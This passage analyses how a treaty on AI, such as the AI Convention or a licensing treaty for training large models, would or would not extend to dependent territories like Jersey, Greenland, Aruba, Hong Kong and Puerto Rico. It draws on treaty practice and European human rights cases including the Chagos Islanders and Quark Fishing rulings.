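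Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a domestic matter. Bailiwick Express' *P&R seeks assurances over domestic autonomy* reported that during the dispute the Lord Chancellor assured Guernsey that Parliament should not legislate for the islands "on domestic matters" without their consent. Jersey would probably regard the licensing of a data centre in its capital as domestic. Britain could reply that the licence carries out a treaty, and that treaties are its responsibility. But a clause limited to international obligations helps Britain only when such an obligation exists, and there would usually be none to enforce in Jersey if Britain had not extended the AI treaty there.

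Since then, the government has handled at least one similar case differently, seeking each Crown Dependency's consent to a permissive extent clause in the 2025 bill implementing the UN's high seas treaty. Only the Isle of Man consented in time, so ministers added only that island, according to Parallel Parliament's *Biodiversity Beyond National Jurisdiction Bill Debate* (2025). A British AI bill would probably follow this model, which leaves each dependency free to stay out.

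### Entrustment and the Pacific trade agreement

A territory can also make some agreements itself with Britain's permission, known as entrustment. The Colonial Office's *International Agreements Entered into by Non-Self-Governing Territories* (1956) rejected the idea that colonial governments had an implied general authority to conclude international agreements, since Britain was responsible for their foreign relations. Entrustment now takes two forms. A general entrustment lets a Crown Dependency open talks on certain kinds of agreement, currently those on double taxation and tax information exchange, without asking each time. For an investment treaty, the dependency needs an individual entrustment for that negotiation. In both cases, Britain must approve the final text before the dependency signs.

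Jersey's external relations minister told the Justice Committee that approval sometimes took an "excruciating time". The committee wanted general entrustments for more subjects, but the responsible British minister doubted that the Crown Dependencies were ready. Jersey could in principle seek an individual entrustment for an AI agreement with, say, Singapore, but an entrustment would not let it join the AI Convention, which is open only to states and the EU.

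The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade agreement among countries around the Pacific, shows that a willing territory can still end up outside a treaty. Britain joined an existing group of eleven members, and the Crown Dependencies, whose economies rest largely on services, wanted to join for both goods and services. They got much less. The UK Government's *Accession protocol of the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2023) divides the agreement's chapters as follows:

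| Chapters | Position of Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man |
|---|---|
| Trade in goods and related rules | The chapters applied from the start |
| Nine others, including competition, labour and environment | They apply after 24 months, except in Alderney and Sark, where all parties must first agree |
| Eight others, including services, investment, electronic commerce and intellectual property | They do not apply unless all parties agree to an extension |

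The protocol took effect on 15 December 2024, according to the WTO's *CPTPP* entry, so the second group is due to start applying on 15 December 2026. Electronic commerce, the chapter closest to AI, remains in the last group of eight chapters. Britain and the other members have recorded only that they intend to discuss extending those chapters, in the UK Government's *CPTPP* joint declaration (2023).

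Britain therefore cannot add a territory to CPTPP by itself, although it could add one to the AI Convention under Article 32. To remove a territory from CPTPP, Britain must give 24 months' notice and consult the other parties, whereas withdrawal under the AI Convention takes about four months. An AI treaty could adopt the 24-month notice period without requiring every party to approve an extension.

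The negotiations may explain why the result was so partial. The trade minister, Greg Hands, told the Justice Committee that the eleven countries had sometimes struggled to understand the differences between the islands. Island officials were not in the negotiating room, though they eventually met the other members. Guernsey complained that it once had less than 48 hours to review new wording on territorial extent. The islands did better in Britain's May 2026 agreement with the Gulf states, the first British free trade agreement to cover them beyond goods, according to the Isle of Man Government's *UK trade deal includes Isle of Man services* (2026).

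### AI policy in the territories

A territory asked to join an AI treaty would have to complete its table using existing law and policy. In 2025 and 2026, the governments with the most visible AI work were writing policies and guidance and setting up advisory bodies, but had not yet legislated on AI itself.

Jersey set up an AI Council in November 2025 to coordinate industry, government and regulators. The council has "no policy or decision-making mandate", according to Digital Jersey's *Jersey AI Council launched to champion joined-up AI adoption* (2025). Its work led to the *AI Playbook for Jersey*, a framework for responsible adoption, in March 2026. Guernsey's financial regulator, the GFSC, encourages firms to use AI and lets them do so under existing rules without specific approval, according to its *Policy Statement* (2026). In January 2026 an amendment to Guernsey's government work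 plan proposed studying a dedicated AI office and cited the Isle of Man as a model.

Bermuda's minister for digital innovation updated parliament in March 2025 on a policy for the government's own use of AI (Bernews published the statement). A year later, the government was working with the American company Near AI to deploy AI in public services, according to The Royal Gazette's *Government partners with US firm to deploy AI* (2026).

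The Cayman Islands have come closest to considering a statute. The Cayman Independent (2026) reported that their civil service completed its first AI policy in March 2026 and that a taskforce was due to make recommendations by the end of May. Premier André Ebanks told parliament that the findings would help decide whether to pass a separate AI law or amend existing ones. Legislation may still be several years away, according to the Cayman Compass.

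These policies might meet much of what the AI Convention requires, because its duties are general and the FCDO accepts measures other than legislation. Data protection and human rights law could fill some of the remaining rows. None of the policies would be enough for a treaty that required licences to train large models.

### An AI treaty ratified tomorrow

If Britain ratified such a licensing treaty for the United Kingdom alone, and the treaty used the timetable in Article 32 for later extensions, it would not initially cover Jersey, Bermuda or South Georgia, a South Atlantic island territory with no permanent population.

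| | Jersey | Bermuda | South Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to ask | Island government | Island government | No elected government exists |
| Consultation | At least 6 weeks | Normally at least 4 weeks | Mostly between British officials |
| Who would probably make the law | States Assembly, with royal assent | Bermuda's parliament | London or its appointed commissioner |
| Official stages after a request | About 10 weeks | About 8 weeks | No need to wait for a local request |
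| Likeliest cause of delay | New law and royal assent | New law and a capable regulator | Nobody in London gives it priority |

Jersey's government would first have to decide that it wanted the treaty, then draft a licensing law and find someone to enforce it. After the States Assembly passed the law, the Ministry of Justice would review it, and the Privy Council, through which the King approves Channel Islands laws, would have to consider it. Guernsey's minister told the Justice Committee that waiting for the council's quarterly meetings was a problem in urgent cases. Jersey's assembly approved its Cyber Security Law in January 2026, for example, but the law still needed the council's approval before it could take effect later in the year, according to Channel Eye's *States Assembly approves Cyber Security Law* (2026).

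If Jersey had its law in place and requested extension on 1 March 2027, the ten weeks of official work would end on 10 May. Under Article 32's timetable, the treaty would then apply in Jersey from 1 September. That is six months, assuming no queries or missed deadlines. Including the time needed to make the law, the process seems likely to take more than a year. Jersey could shorten this by agreeing to a permissive extent clause in the British Act implementing the treaty, then asking for an Order in Council.

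Bermuda could finish the official stages slightly sooner. An application on 1 March would take effect on 1 August if the governor forwarded the formal request promptly. But Bermuda's government might see little benefit in licensing a kind of training that nobody does there, and could reasonably give other treaties priority. If it declined, the UK government could press it to accept or legislate without its consent. Judging by past practice, it would probably do neither unless a large data centre was already planned.

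South Georgia has no residents to request that a treaty be extended to it, so the treaty will not apply there unless an official in London thinks to include it. Extension should be simplest there, because no local parliament has to agree. Britain could include South Georgia in the original ratification and make any necessary law by Order in Council.

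## Greenland, Hong Kong and the territories of other states

Most other states with dependent territories do not follow Britain's practice. When Denmark, France or the United States ratifies a treaty, the treaty normally covers their territories unless they exclude them. The Netherlands and China decide treaty by treaty, and New Zealand leaves out Tokelau until it has consulted the people there. A territory with a strong government of its own can usually get itself excluded, so the default often matters less than it seems to. For AI, the most important of these territories is Hong Kong, a large trading centre where Beijing makes the final decision on whether a treaty applies.

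### Denmark

The Kingdom of Denmark consists of Denmark proper, Greenland and the Faroe Islands. It is a single party in international law, so Denmark and Greenland cannot join the same treaty separately, as the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs explained to foreign embassies in a *Circular Note* (2005). Within that limit, Greenland and the Faroe Islands can make some treaties themselves. The *Act on Greenland Self-Government* (Danish Prime Minister's Office, 2009) lets Greenland's government conclude agreements on the Kingdom's behalf if they concern only Greenland and only fields it has taken over from Copenhagen. The Faroese government has had a similar power since 2005.

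Most AI treaties would fall outside these powers, which do not cover defence and security policy, agreements that also apply to Denmark, or agreements negotiated within an international organisation to which the Kingdom belongs. Greenland could probably make an agreement with Canada on AI tools for schools, but it could not by itself join a UN treaty on training large models.

For treaties of that kind, Greenland relies on section 13 of the Act, which requires the Danish government to ask for Greenland's comments before it concludes any treaty of particular importance to the island. If Denmark then goes ahead without Greenland's consent, the treaty "shall, to the widest extent possible, have no effect for Greenland". Denmark does this through a territorial reservation, a declaration that its ratification does not cover the island. Danish ratifications normally include both territories, but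 Greenland has a good chance of being left out of a treaty if its government objects in time.

When Denmark joined the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2016, it excluded Greenland at the request of Greenland's government. According to Ea Energianalyse's *Impact analysis of the Paris Agreement on Greenlandic society* (2023), the government feared that climate rules would hold back the economy, especially new mines. It also objected that the agreement had no binding reference to the rights of indigenous peoples.

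The analysis that a later Greenlandic government commissioned largely removed the economic objection. The Danish government's legal adviser had concluded that Greenland could set a different emissions target from Denmark's and exempt mining and shipping from it. Greenland's parliament voted in November 2023 to join the Paris Agreement, and the responsible minister said the agreement would not hinder development, according to UNRIC's *Greenland signs up for Paris Agreement*.

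This solution worked because the Paris Agreement lets each party choose its own target. The AI Convention gives parties some similar freedom over private companies, but a treaty with a fixed licensing threshold would not give them that freedom. Developers have already proposed data centres in Greenland, and a Greenlandic government that hoped to attract them might object to such a treaty for the same reason its predecessor gave about mines.

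Denmark's exclusions of Greenland from treaties can last more than a decade. In 2014 it excluded Greenland from the protocol that lets people complain to a UN committee about breaches of the disability convention, and it withdrew the exclusion only in March 2026, according to the United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2026). A similar exclusion from a 2001 treaty on toxic chemicals ended in March 2024 (United Nations' *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024)). Denmark still makes new exclusions, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article 8 of the Rome Statute* lists one for Greenland and the Faroe Islands dated January 2025.

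The subject of an AI treaty would affect how easily Greenland could stay out of it. In papers attached to its 2005 note, the Danish government said that it can usually join a treaty for Denmark alone and let Greenland decide for itself, but not in certain fields, such as human rights. The disability protocol shows that this exception is not absolute. Still, Denmark would probably be more reluctant to exclude Greenland from an AI treaty about human rights than from one about industrial licensing.

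Greenland could have less choice if the Danish government classified a treaty on the most capable AI models as security policy, which it might do. Copenhagen cannot transfer foreign, defence or security policy to the island. The Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS, 2020) warned that defining security policy broadly would roll back Greenland's autonomy. Copenhagen would still have political reasons to consult Greenland. Olsvig and Gad (2025), in *Kalaallit Nunaat as a foreign and security policy actor*, find that Greenland has gained a distinct influence on the Kingdom's Arctic security policy.

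Even if Greenland agreed to a treaty, the Danish and Greenlandic parliaments might both have to pass laws to implement it. The 2009 Act lists fields that Greenland may take over, including company law, financial regulation and radio communications, but not AI or computing. Denmark legislates in any field that Greenland has not taken over. A licensing system for AI training could therefore require a Danish law on companies and a Greenlandic one on energy or land use.

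### The Netherlands

The Kingdom of the Netherlands consists of four countries: the Netherlands, Aruba, Curaçao and Sint Maarten. Only the Kingdom can conclude treaties, but it can ratify one for some of its countries and add the others later. Under the Kingdom's Charter, the three Caribbean countries can refuse to be bound by economic and financial agreements if they give reasons. The Kingdom can also leave out Bonaire, Saba and Sint Eustatius, although they are part of the country of the Netherlands.

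The delays can be long. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, a 1994 agreement on seabed mining entered into force for the European Netherlands in 1996, for the Netherlands Antilles in 2009 and for Aruba in 2014. The Antilles, which by then included the five Dutch Caribbean islands other than Aruba, broke up in 2010. The database now lists each island separately to show where the agreement applies.

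One cause of delay is a shortage of staff and expertise. In 2022 the Dutch foreign minister, replying for the Kingdom's government, said that a lack of institutional capacity was an important bottleneck in negotiating, approving and carrying out treaties, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Caribbean countries insufficiently involved in international treaties* (2022).

The same problem has arisen with human rights treaties. In early 2019 the UN disability convention and the European convention on violence against women applied only in the European Netherlands, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Human rights treaties often only valid in the Dutch part of the Kingdom* (2019). The Advisory Council on International Affairs' *Fundamental Rights in the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2018) argued that such treaties should apply throughout the Kingdom. It pointed out that the Kingdom urges other states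 to join them, including some with less capacity than its own Caribbean countries.

An AI treaty would compete for priority with the treaties that the Kingdom of the Netherlands has yet to implement in its Caribbean territories. A joint commission of the Kingdom's four countries manages a list of seven human rights treaties that await implementation in at least one of these territories, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Implementation of Key Human Rights Treaties in Dutch Caribbean Faces Delays*. The Kingdom has also prioritised other treaties, on subjects including cybercrime, labour and the environment. Unless Aruba or Curaçao asked for priority, an AI licensing treaty would probably apply in the European Netherlands for years before it applied to them.

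### France

A French ratification normally covers the whole Republic, including its overseas territories, but French law takes effect differently across them. Under Article 73 of the constitution, national laws apply automatically in overseas departments such as Réunion, with adaptations where needed. Article 74 gives collectivities such as French Polynesia their own statutes, and New Caledonia has a separate section of the constitution. Many national laws apply in French Polynesia and New Caledonia only if the French parliament expressly extends them. Both territories also make their own law in many fields, and they can negotiate some international agreements in those fields under conditions that French law sets.

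France can exclude territories such as New Caledonia from a treaty, as it did when it ratified the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 2002. It ratified together with the European Community and its other members, which had promised a joint cut in emissions, and declared that its ratification did not apply to French territories outside the Community treaty. The EU's territorial declaration under the AI Convention makes nearly the same distinction.

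If France ratified an AI licensing treaty without such a declaration, the treaty would apply in New Caledonia from the first day, but the operator of a data centre there might have no duty to get a licence. The French parliament might not have extended the licensing law to the territory, or the subject might be a matter for New Caledonia's own legislature. This problem would rarely arise in Réunion, because national law normally applies there automatically.

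### New Zealand

New Zealand's only dependent territory with a permanent population is Tokelau, three atolls with about 1,500 people. When New Zealand ratifies a treaty, it usually declares that the treaty will not extend to Tokelau until it has consulted the territory and notified the depositary. It ratified the Paris Agreement on these terms in October 2016 and extended it to Tokelau in November 2017. That thirteen-month delay was shorter than is typical for Greenland or Aruba, perhaps because rising seas threaten the atolls.

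The Cook Islands and Niue govern themselves in free association with New Zealand and can make their own treaties, though their people are New Zealand citizens. In 1988 New Zealand told the UN that its future treaty actions would not extend to them. The UN Secretary-General recognised the full treaty-making capacity of the Cook Islands in 1992 and of Niue in 1994. Both joined the Paris Agreement themselves in 2016.

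New Zealand can object to agreements the Cook Islands signs, but it can't simply cancel them. In February 2025 the Cook Islands signed a partnership agreement with China. New Zealand complained that it had not been properly consulted and later paused some of its funding to the islands.

An AI treaty that New Zealand ratified would therefore not cover a company in the Cook Islands, and New Zealand could not extend it there. The Cook Islands would have to join the treaty themselves, and its terms would have to allow this. Under the AI Convention, they would need an invitation, as Russia would. Drafters who think of the Cook Islands as a New Zealand territory could easily forget to include a way for them to join.

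### China

Under Article 153 of the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitutional document, the Central People's Government in Beijing decides whether an agreement that China has joined will apply to Hong Kong. It must decide "in accordance with the circumstances and needs" of the city and after seeking the views of the city's government (Constitutional and Mainland Affairs Bureau's *Multilateral treaties applicable to HKSAR*), but it does not need the city's consent. Article 138 of Macao's Basic Law sets a similar rule.

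Hong Kong can also make some agreements itself, under the name "Hong Kong, China", in fields including trade, finance and communications, according to the Constitutional and Mainland Affairs Bureau's *Bilateral agreements applicable to HKSAR*. It might use this power to make a trade agreement with rules on AI services. However, like Jersey under an entrustment, it could not join a treaty open only to states.

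In June 1997, just before it took over Hong Kong from Britain, China sent the UN Secretary-General a note on how treaties would apply there. The compilation *Reservations and Declarations* reprints the note. China listed the treaties that would apply in the city and promised to "carry out separately the formalities" for any other treaty it decided to apply there. China said this would not be necessary for treaties on foreign affairs or defence, or for those that by their nature must cover a state's entire territory. It sent a similar note about Macao in 1999, but did not restate this exception for future treaties.

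Other governments therefore cannot always tell what China's silence means. If China ratified an AI treaty without mentioning Hong Kong, the treaty would cover the city if it concerned defence, but probably not if it concerned company regulation. A treaty on licensing the training of large models could arguably fall into either category, and nothing in the note indicates who would settle a disagreement. In the Sanum case, judges and arbitrators spent years considering what a similar silence about Macao meant.

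China usually declares whether a treaty applies to Hong Kong. When it joined the Arms Trade Treaty in July 2020, it declared the same day that the treaty applied to Hong Kong and Macao, according to the United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* (2020). Other treaties were extended to Hong Kong long after China joined them. China ratified the UN climate convention in 1993 but sent its notice about Hong Kong in 2003 (WIPO's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*). The UN convention on international sales has bound China since 1988 but began to apply in Hong Kong only in December 2022, according to China Justice Observer's *China Extends CISG to Hong Kong* (2022).

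China accepted the Kigali Amendment in June 2021 for Macao but not for Hong Kong, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2021). The amendment adds hydrofluorocarbons to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and requires parties to reduce them. Hydrofluorocarbons are powerful greenhouse gases used in air conditioners.

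Hong Kong's government began asking traders for their views that August, but the pandemic interrupted the work. It held a public consultation in 2023 and introduced a bill in December 2024. Once the law was in place, it planned to write to Beijing asking for the amendment to apply (Hong Kong Legislative Council, *Ozone Layer Protection (Amendment) Bill 2024*, 2024). The legislature amended the law in April 2025, and import quotas began that December (Hong Kong Government, 2025). Preparation took more than four years, even though the city broadly supported the treaty and had no manufacturers to oppose it.

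This order of events closely resembles the British procedure. Beijing appears to have accepted the same order for a protocol on the sale of children. It kept the protocol from applying in Hong Kong until the city had passed a law, as the city's government had suggested (*CRC Optional Protocol (Sale of Children)*). The legal difference is that Beijing could include Hong Kong at once if it wished.

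China also arranged for different duties within its own territory. The Montreal Protocol gives developing countries more time to comply, and mainland China qualifies, but Beijing declared that the extra time does not apply to Hong Kong or Macao. Hong Kong therefore planned to cut its use of hydrofluorocarbons to 60% of the baseline in the years to 2028 and to 15% by 2036. An AI treaty with lighter duties for developing countries would also raise the question of whether Hong Kong qualifies for them.

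Later amendments to a treaty can also create new gaps. The Montreal Protocol has applied in Hong Kong since 1988, when Britain extended it, but the Kigali Amendment needed a new decision to apply there. Denmark extended the protocol to the Faroe Islands in 1997 but two of its older amendments only in 2007, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Ratification declaration notes*. If an AI treaty required a formal amendment each time its computing threshold changed, a territory could remain under an outdated threshold for years.

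### Hong Kong and AI chips

Hong Kong has about 7.5 million people, its own company register and courts, and a customs border with the mainland. A treaty that covered mainland China but not Hong Kong would leave out a major port next to Shenzhen, the centre of China's electronics industry. A company subject to licensing in Shenzhen could buy chips or rent computing power through a Hong Kong subsidiary. Few dependent territories could offer a company these advantages. Hong Kong's status is therefore unusually important in any AI agreement that includes China.

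The United States already treats Hong Kong as part of China for chip exports. The Commerce Department ended the city's separate status under its export rules in December 2020, so the limits on advanced AI chips that it imposed on China in October 2022 applied there too. It extended the limits to Macao in January 2023. The United States has changed them several times since.

Reporters and prosecutors have described several ways Hong Kong companies helped get around these limits. In August 2024 The New York Times reported that a business owner from Shenzhen had shipped servers with more than 2,000 advanced Nvidia chips from Hong Kong to the mainland that April, in a deal worth $103 million. A year later US prosecutors charged two people in California with sending chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, and said the payments came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland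 China. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against two men it accused of conspiring with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company to evade the controls.

These cases establish that traders have used Hong Kong for shipping and payment, but not how large the trade is, and some of the evidence consists of accusations. The cases also involve US rules that Hong Kong does not accept. Its government enforces UN sanctions but not sanctions that other countries impose on their own, so a trader who breaks a US chip rule does not necessarily break Hong Kong law.

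A treaty could change that if Beijing applied it to the city, because Hong Kong would then have to make and enforce its own rules. Hong Kong's customs officers already license trade in other sensitive goods, so it has more to build on than most dependent territories. But if Beijing followed the same sequence as with the Kigali Amendment, the treaty might not apply in Hong Kong until several years after it bound the mainland. Other parties would have good reason to ask China to name Hong Kong and Macao when it ratifies, as it did when it joined the Arms Trade Treaty.

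From 2033, the Kigali Amendment also bars its parties from trading hydrofluorocarbons with non-parties. If they treated an excluded Hong Kong as a non-party, its importers would lose their suppliers. An AI treaty could include a similar ban on chip exports to places outside it, which would probably give both Hong Kong and Beijing a strong reason to end an exclusion.

### The United States

The United States has five inhabited territories: Puerto Rico, Guam, the US Virgin Islands, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. The Constitution gives Congress power to legislate for them, and a treaty normally covers them without a separate extension or their consent. The United States can exclude them in the text of a treaty, as its income tax treaties typically do by defining "United States" to leave out the territories.

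The United States and Britain treated their territories differently under the Paris Agreement. The United States joined in September 2016 without a territorial declaration, so the agreement covered Puerto Rico and Guam as soon as it entered into force. Britain ratified two months later for the United Kingdom alone and added Jersey only in 2022. Washington notified the UN on 27 January 2025 that it was leaving, according to CGTN's *UN confirms U.S.'s notification of withdrawal from Paris Agreement* (2025). The withdrawal took effect a year later and also applied to Puerto Rico and Guam, regardless of what their governments wanted.

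If the United States ratified an AI licensing treaty in the ordinary way, the treaty would cover data centres in Puerto Rico from the start, and Congress could apply a federal licensing law there directly. The AI Convention's clause for federal states could complicate this if the US government treated a territory like one of the fifty states. Relying on the clause would be harder to justify for Guam than for California, because Congress can legislate for Guam on any subject, including those it must leave to California.

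| State and territories | Default | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: Overseas Territories and Crown Dependencies | Excluded unless named | Extension, normally at the territory's request |
| Denmark: Greenland and the Faroe Islands | Included unless excluded | Territorial reservation, often at the territory's request |
| Netherlands: Aruba, Curaçao and Sint Maarten | Decided case by case | Ratification names the parts of the Kingdom it covers |
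| France: overseas territories | Included unless excluded | Declaration by France |
| New Zealand: Tokelau | Excluded unless named | Declaration after consulting Tokelau |
| New Zealand: Cook Islands and Niue | Excluded | They join the treaty themselves |
| China: Hong Kong and Macao | Decided case by case, but included in treaties on defence or foreign affairs | Beijing decides after seeking local views |
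| United States: Puerto Rico, Guam and others | Included unless excluded | Treaty text or declaration |

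## The European Convention on Human Rights and the Chagos Islands

The 1950 European Convention on Human Rights applies in a dependent territory only if the responsible state declares that it does. In two cases, people harmed by British decisions about such territories argued that the Convention or one of its protocols should apply anyway, because the British government had controlled what happened there. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against them both times. The second case concerned the Chagos Islands, whose whole population Britain had removed. Drafters of an AI treaty should therefore not count on a court to close a territorial gap they have written into it.

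### How Article 56 works

Under Article 56 and matching articles in the protocols, the later treaties that add further rights, a state can choose separately for each dependent territory whether to extend the Convention, whether to extend each protocol, and whether to accept individual complaints to the Court. It can extend the Convention at ratification or at any later time, but accepting individual complaints requires a separate declaration. Since a 1998 reform of the Court, states have had to accept such complaints about their home territory. A dependent territory can therefore have the Convention without the property rights in Protocol No. 1, or its residents can have rights but be unable to complain to the Court about violations.

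Once a state has extended the Convention to a territory, it must apply it there "with due regard, however, to local requirements". The Court has usually read these words narrowly. In 1978 it considered the case of Anthony Tyrer, whom an Isle of Man court had sentenced at age 15 to three strokes of the birch. The island's government argued that most residents believed birching deterred crime. The Court held that local opinion did not amount to a requirement, and found the punishment degrading. It was more flexible in 2005, when it let France restrict voting for New Caledonia's congress to people with ten years' residence. That rule came from a political settlement that had ended serious violence.

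Similar wording in an AI treaty might let Bermuda use a simpler licensing procedure than the United Kingdom. If a court followed the Tyrer judgment, Bermuda would not be excused from licensing just because its voters disliked it.

### The fight over colonial clauses

Colonial powers had used such clauses for decades. The Slavery Convention of 1926 covered a state's colonies unless the state excluded them. The European Convention reversed that default, applying to colonies only if the state extended it to them.

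In 1950 governments were arguing about the same kind of clause at the United Nations while drafting a worldwide covenant on human rights. Britain argued that it ought to consult the many colonies that had their own legislatures first, and that without a clause it would have to delay ratification until they had all agreed. Belgium argued that sudden, uniform rules could damage societies at a different stage of development. The Soviet bloc and many Asian, Arab and Latin American governments opposed the clause, replying that universal rights could not depend on a colonial power's permission and that people under colonial rule needed those rights most.

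That December the General Assembly sided with the opponents and asked for an article extending the covenant to every territory a party governed. The two covenants it adopted in 1966 contain neither a colonial clause nor that article.

The Council of Europe had a similar argument with a different result. Léopold Senghor, then a member of the French parliament for Senegal and later Senegal's first president, warned that the clause would turn a European convention on human rights into a convention on the rights of Europeans. The Council's parliamentary assembly voted to remove the clause, but the assembly's role was only advisory, and the governments kept the clause.

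In October 1953 Britain used the clause to extend the Convention to about forty territories, including Mauritius. In 1956 Greece brought the first case by one state against another under the Convention, over British emergency measures in Cyprus. It could do so only because Britain had extended the Convention to Cyprus.

Leaving the clause out of the covenants did not guarantee that they would apply to every dependent territory. When Britain ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1976, it listed the territories it was ratifying for and left out the British Indian Ocean Territory, which consists of the Chagos Islands. The UN committee that monitors the covenant considers that it applies there anyway. The European Court of Human Rights' decision in *Chagos Islanders v. the United Kingdom* (2012) records Britain's answer that the islands had no permanent civilian population. That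 was true only because Britain had removed the people who lived there. The committee cannot enforce its view, so the dispute remains open.

### A fishing licence in South Georgia

In *Quark Fishing Ltd. v. the United Kingdom* (2006), a company registered in the Falkland Islands complained to the European Court of Human Rights about losing a licence to catch Patagonian toothfish off South Georgia. An international commission sets the total catch for each block of ocean in the region, and coastal states enforce the limits. Britain enforced them around South Georgia by licensing individual vessels.

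The company's ship, the *Jacqueline*, had received licences since 1997. According to a 2003 judgment from the Royal Courts of Justice, it had only one known breach of the conservation rules, which was relatively minor. In 2001 South Georgia's officials refused it a licence. The director of fisheries would have granted one, but the Foreign Office intervened because it wanted to avoid diplomatic trouble by giving fewer licences to British-flagged ships and more to foreign ones.

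The Falklands' chief justice declared the refusal unlawful on 1 June 2001. Six days later the foreign secretary formally instructed South Georgia's commissioner on how to allocate the licences, again leaving out the *Jacqueline*. The High Court in London quashed that instruction, finding that the Foreign Office had misjudged the ship's conservation record and had been manifestly unfair.

The company then sought damages for the lost season under the right to property in Protocol No. 1. Britain had extended the Convention to South Georgia, but not this protocol. It had extended both to the Falklands, where the company was registered, but the licence was for South Georgia's waters. Every British court that heard the damages claim rejected it because the protocol did not apply to South Georgia, and in 2006 the European Court unanimously did the same.

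The company argued that the British government controlled South Georgia's officials, and that Article 56 was a relic of colonial government. The Court agreed that the world had changed since 1950, but held that interpretation "cannot unwrite provisions contained in the Convention". Only the states party to the Convention could abolish the system of declarations, by amending the treaty. Britain also did not have to justify its decision not to extend the protocol to South Georgia, since no state has to ratify a protocol even for its metropolitan territory.

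A licensing regime for AI could easily produce the same dispute. Suppose a treaty capped the number of large training runs each year and Britain shared out its quota among operators, including one in the Cayman Islands. To please another government, a minister might refuse the Cayman operator a licence. The operator could probably ask a court to quash the refusal, as the fishing company did. Whether it could get compensation might depend on which human rights protocols Britain had extended to the islands decades earlier.

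The judgment also suggests that a later protocol to an AI treaty would need its own extension to a territory, much as the Kigali Amendment did for Hong Kong. If Britain extended the AI Convention to Bermuda and later ratified a stricter protocol on licensing, it would probably have to name Bermuda again, unless the protocol provided that it applied wherever the convention did.

### The removal of the Chagossians

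The Chagos Islands lie in the middle of the Indian Ocean, about 1,200 miles from Mauritius. In the early 1960s fewer than a thousand people lived there, mostly working on coconut plantations, and some families had been there for generations. In 1964 Britain and the United States began discussing a military base. In 1965 Britain separated the islands from its colony of Mauritius and made them part of a new colony, the British Indian Ocean Territory.

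Between 1967 and 1973 Britain emptied the islands. It stopped some people from returning after visits elsewhere, and moved others to Mauritius or the Seychelles. Officials told the islanders that the plantation company was closing and that anyone who stayed would have no supplies. Internal documents describe how treating the islands as having no permanent population would avoid difficulties at the UN. From 1971 it was a crime to enter or remain without a permit.

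In 1973 Britain paid £650,000 to Mauritius for resettlement. In 1982 it agreed to pay another £4 million to settle a lawsuit, and 1,344 islanders in Mauritius received £2,976 each. About 500 in the Seychelles received nothing. Nearly all those who were paid signed or thumbprinted forms in English giving up further claims, though many later said they had not understood them.

In 2000 the High Court in London held that the 1971 ban was unlawful, and the government briefly allowed islanders back, except to Diego Garcia, where the base is. It banned them again in 2004 by Order in Council. The House of Lords upheld the new ban in 2008 by three votes to two. In dissent, Lord Bingham rejected the argument that losing the right mattered little because it had little practical value, reasoning that this also gave the government less reason to take it away.

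### What the European Court decided in 2012

A total of 1,786 islanders and descendants authorised the case. The European Court of Human Rights considered several ways the Convention might have applied, then declared the case inadmissible by a majority.

The islanders first relied on the 1953 declaration for Mauritius, which had covered the islands while they belonged to that colony. Britain had never withdrawn it, and the islanders thought it absurd that a state could escape its duties by renaming a territory. The government answered that a declaration applies to a political entity, not a fixed area of land. On this view, the declaration lapsed for the islands in 1965, when they ceased to be part of the colony, and for Mauritius at independence in 1968.

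The House of Lords had already accepted in 2008 that the declaration had lapsed, but the European Court did not have to decide the point. Britain first accepted individual complaints in January 1966, two months after separating the islands from Mauritius, and it never accepted them for the new territory. Even if the declaration had survived, the islanders would have had no right to bring a complaint to the Court under it.

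The government's theory could create gaps in other treaties. If Britain extended an AI treaty to the Turks and Caicos Islands, then made one of those islands a separate territory to host data centres, the treaty would stop applying there under that theory, without any notice of withdrawal. The depositary's records would still show an extension to the Turks and Caicos.

The islanders also argued that British officials had taken the important decisions in London, where the Convention plainly applied. The Court rejected this because the measures took effect in the islands. It had taken the same approach to NATO's bombing of Belgrade, which governments planned partly in countries bound by the Convention. The Court also found that complete British control did not make the islands part of the United Kingdom, and that islanders who had since moved to the United Kingdom did not bring their complaints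 under the Convention by doing so.

The Court did accept that the Convention covered the fairness of the islanders' trials in English courts, since those took place in the United Kingdom. But it found nothing unfair in how the judges had handled the cases.

The Court's final ground for rejecting the case was the 1982 settlement. It held that islanders who had accepted money could no longer claim to be victims, that those who had not taken part should have sued at the time, and that people born later had never had a home on the islands. It also found that the 2004 ban on return took nothing from the islanders in practice, since nobody could live there without funding that Britain refused to provide. This reasoning is hard to accept, because it lets Britain's refusal to pay for a return excuse its decision to forbid one. The Court nevertheless called the islanders' original treatment "callous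 and shameful".

### Why control was not enough

The main objection to these rulings is that the Convention can bind a state in foreign countries that it controls. Article 1 requires a state to secure rights to everyone within its "jurisdiction", which normally means its territory. The Court recognises exceptions where a state's agents have authority over a person or where its forces have effective control of an area. In *Al-Skeini* (2011), it held that Britain owed the Convention's protection to Iraqi civilians whom British soldiers killed in Basra, because Britain had taken over responsibility for security there and its soldiers had exercised authority over the civilians.

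Britain had warned the Court that this would lead to an odd result. Britain could choose whether the Convention applied to an overseas territory it had held for decades, but not whether it applied to a foreign city its army held for months. Britain was arguing against applying the Convention in Iraq, but the Court applied it there anyway. The islanders then used the same contrast to argue that the Convention should apply in the Chagos Islands.

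The European Court of Human Rights based its answer on the Convention's text. In *Al-Skeini* itself, it had described effective control as "clearly separate and distinct" from cases where a state has not extended the Convention to a territory by a declaration under Article 56. States nearly always control their own dependent territories, so if control were sufficient, a declaration would rarely make any difference. The Court accepted that colonial remnants might be anachronistic, but it could not ignore an article that was still in force "merely because of a perceived need to right an injustice".

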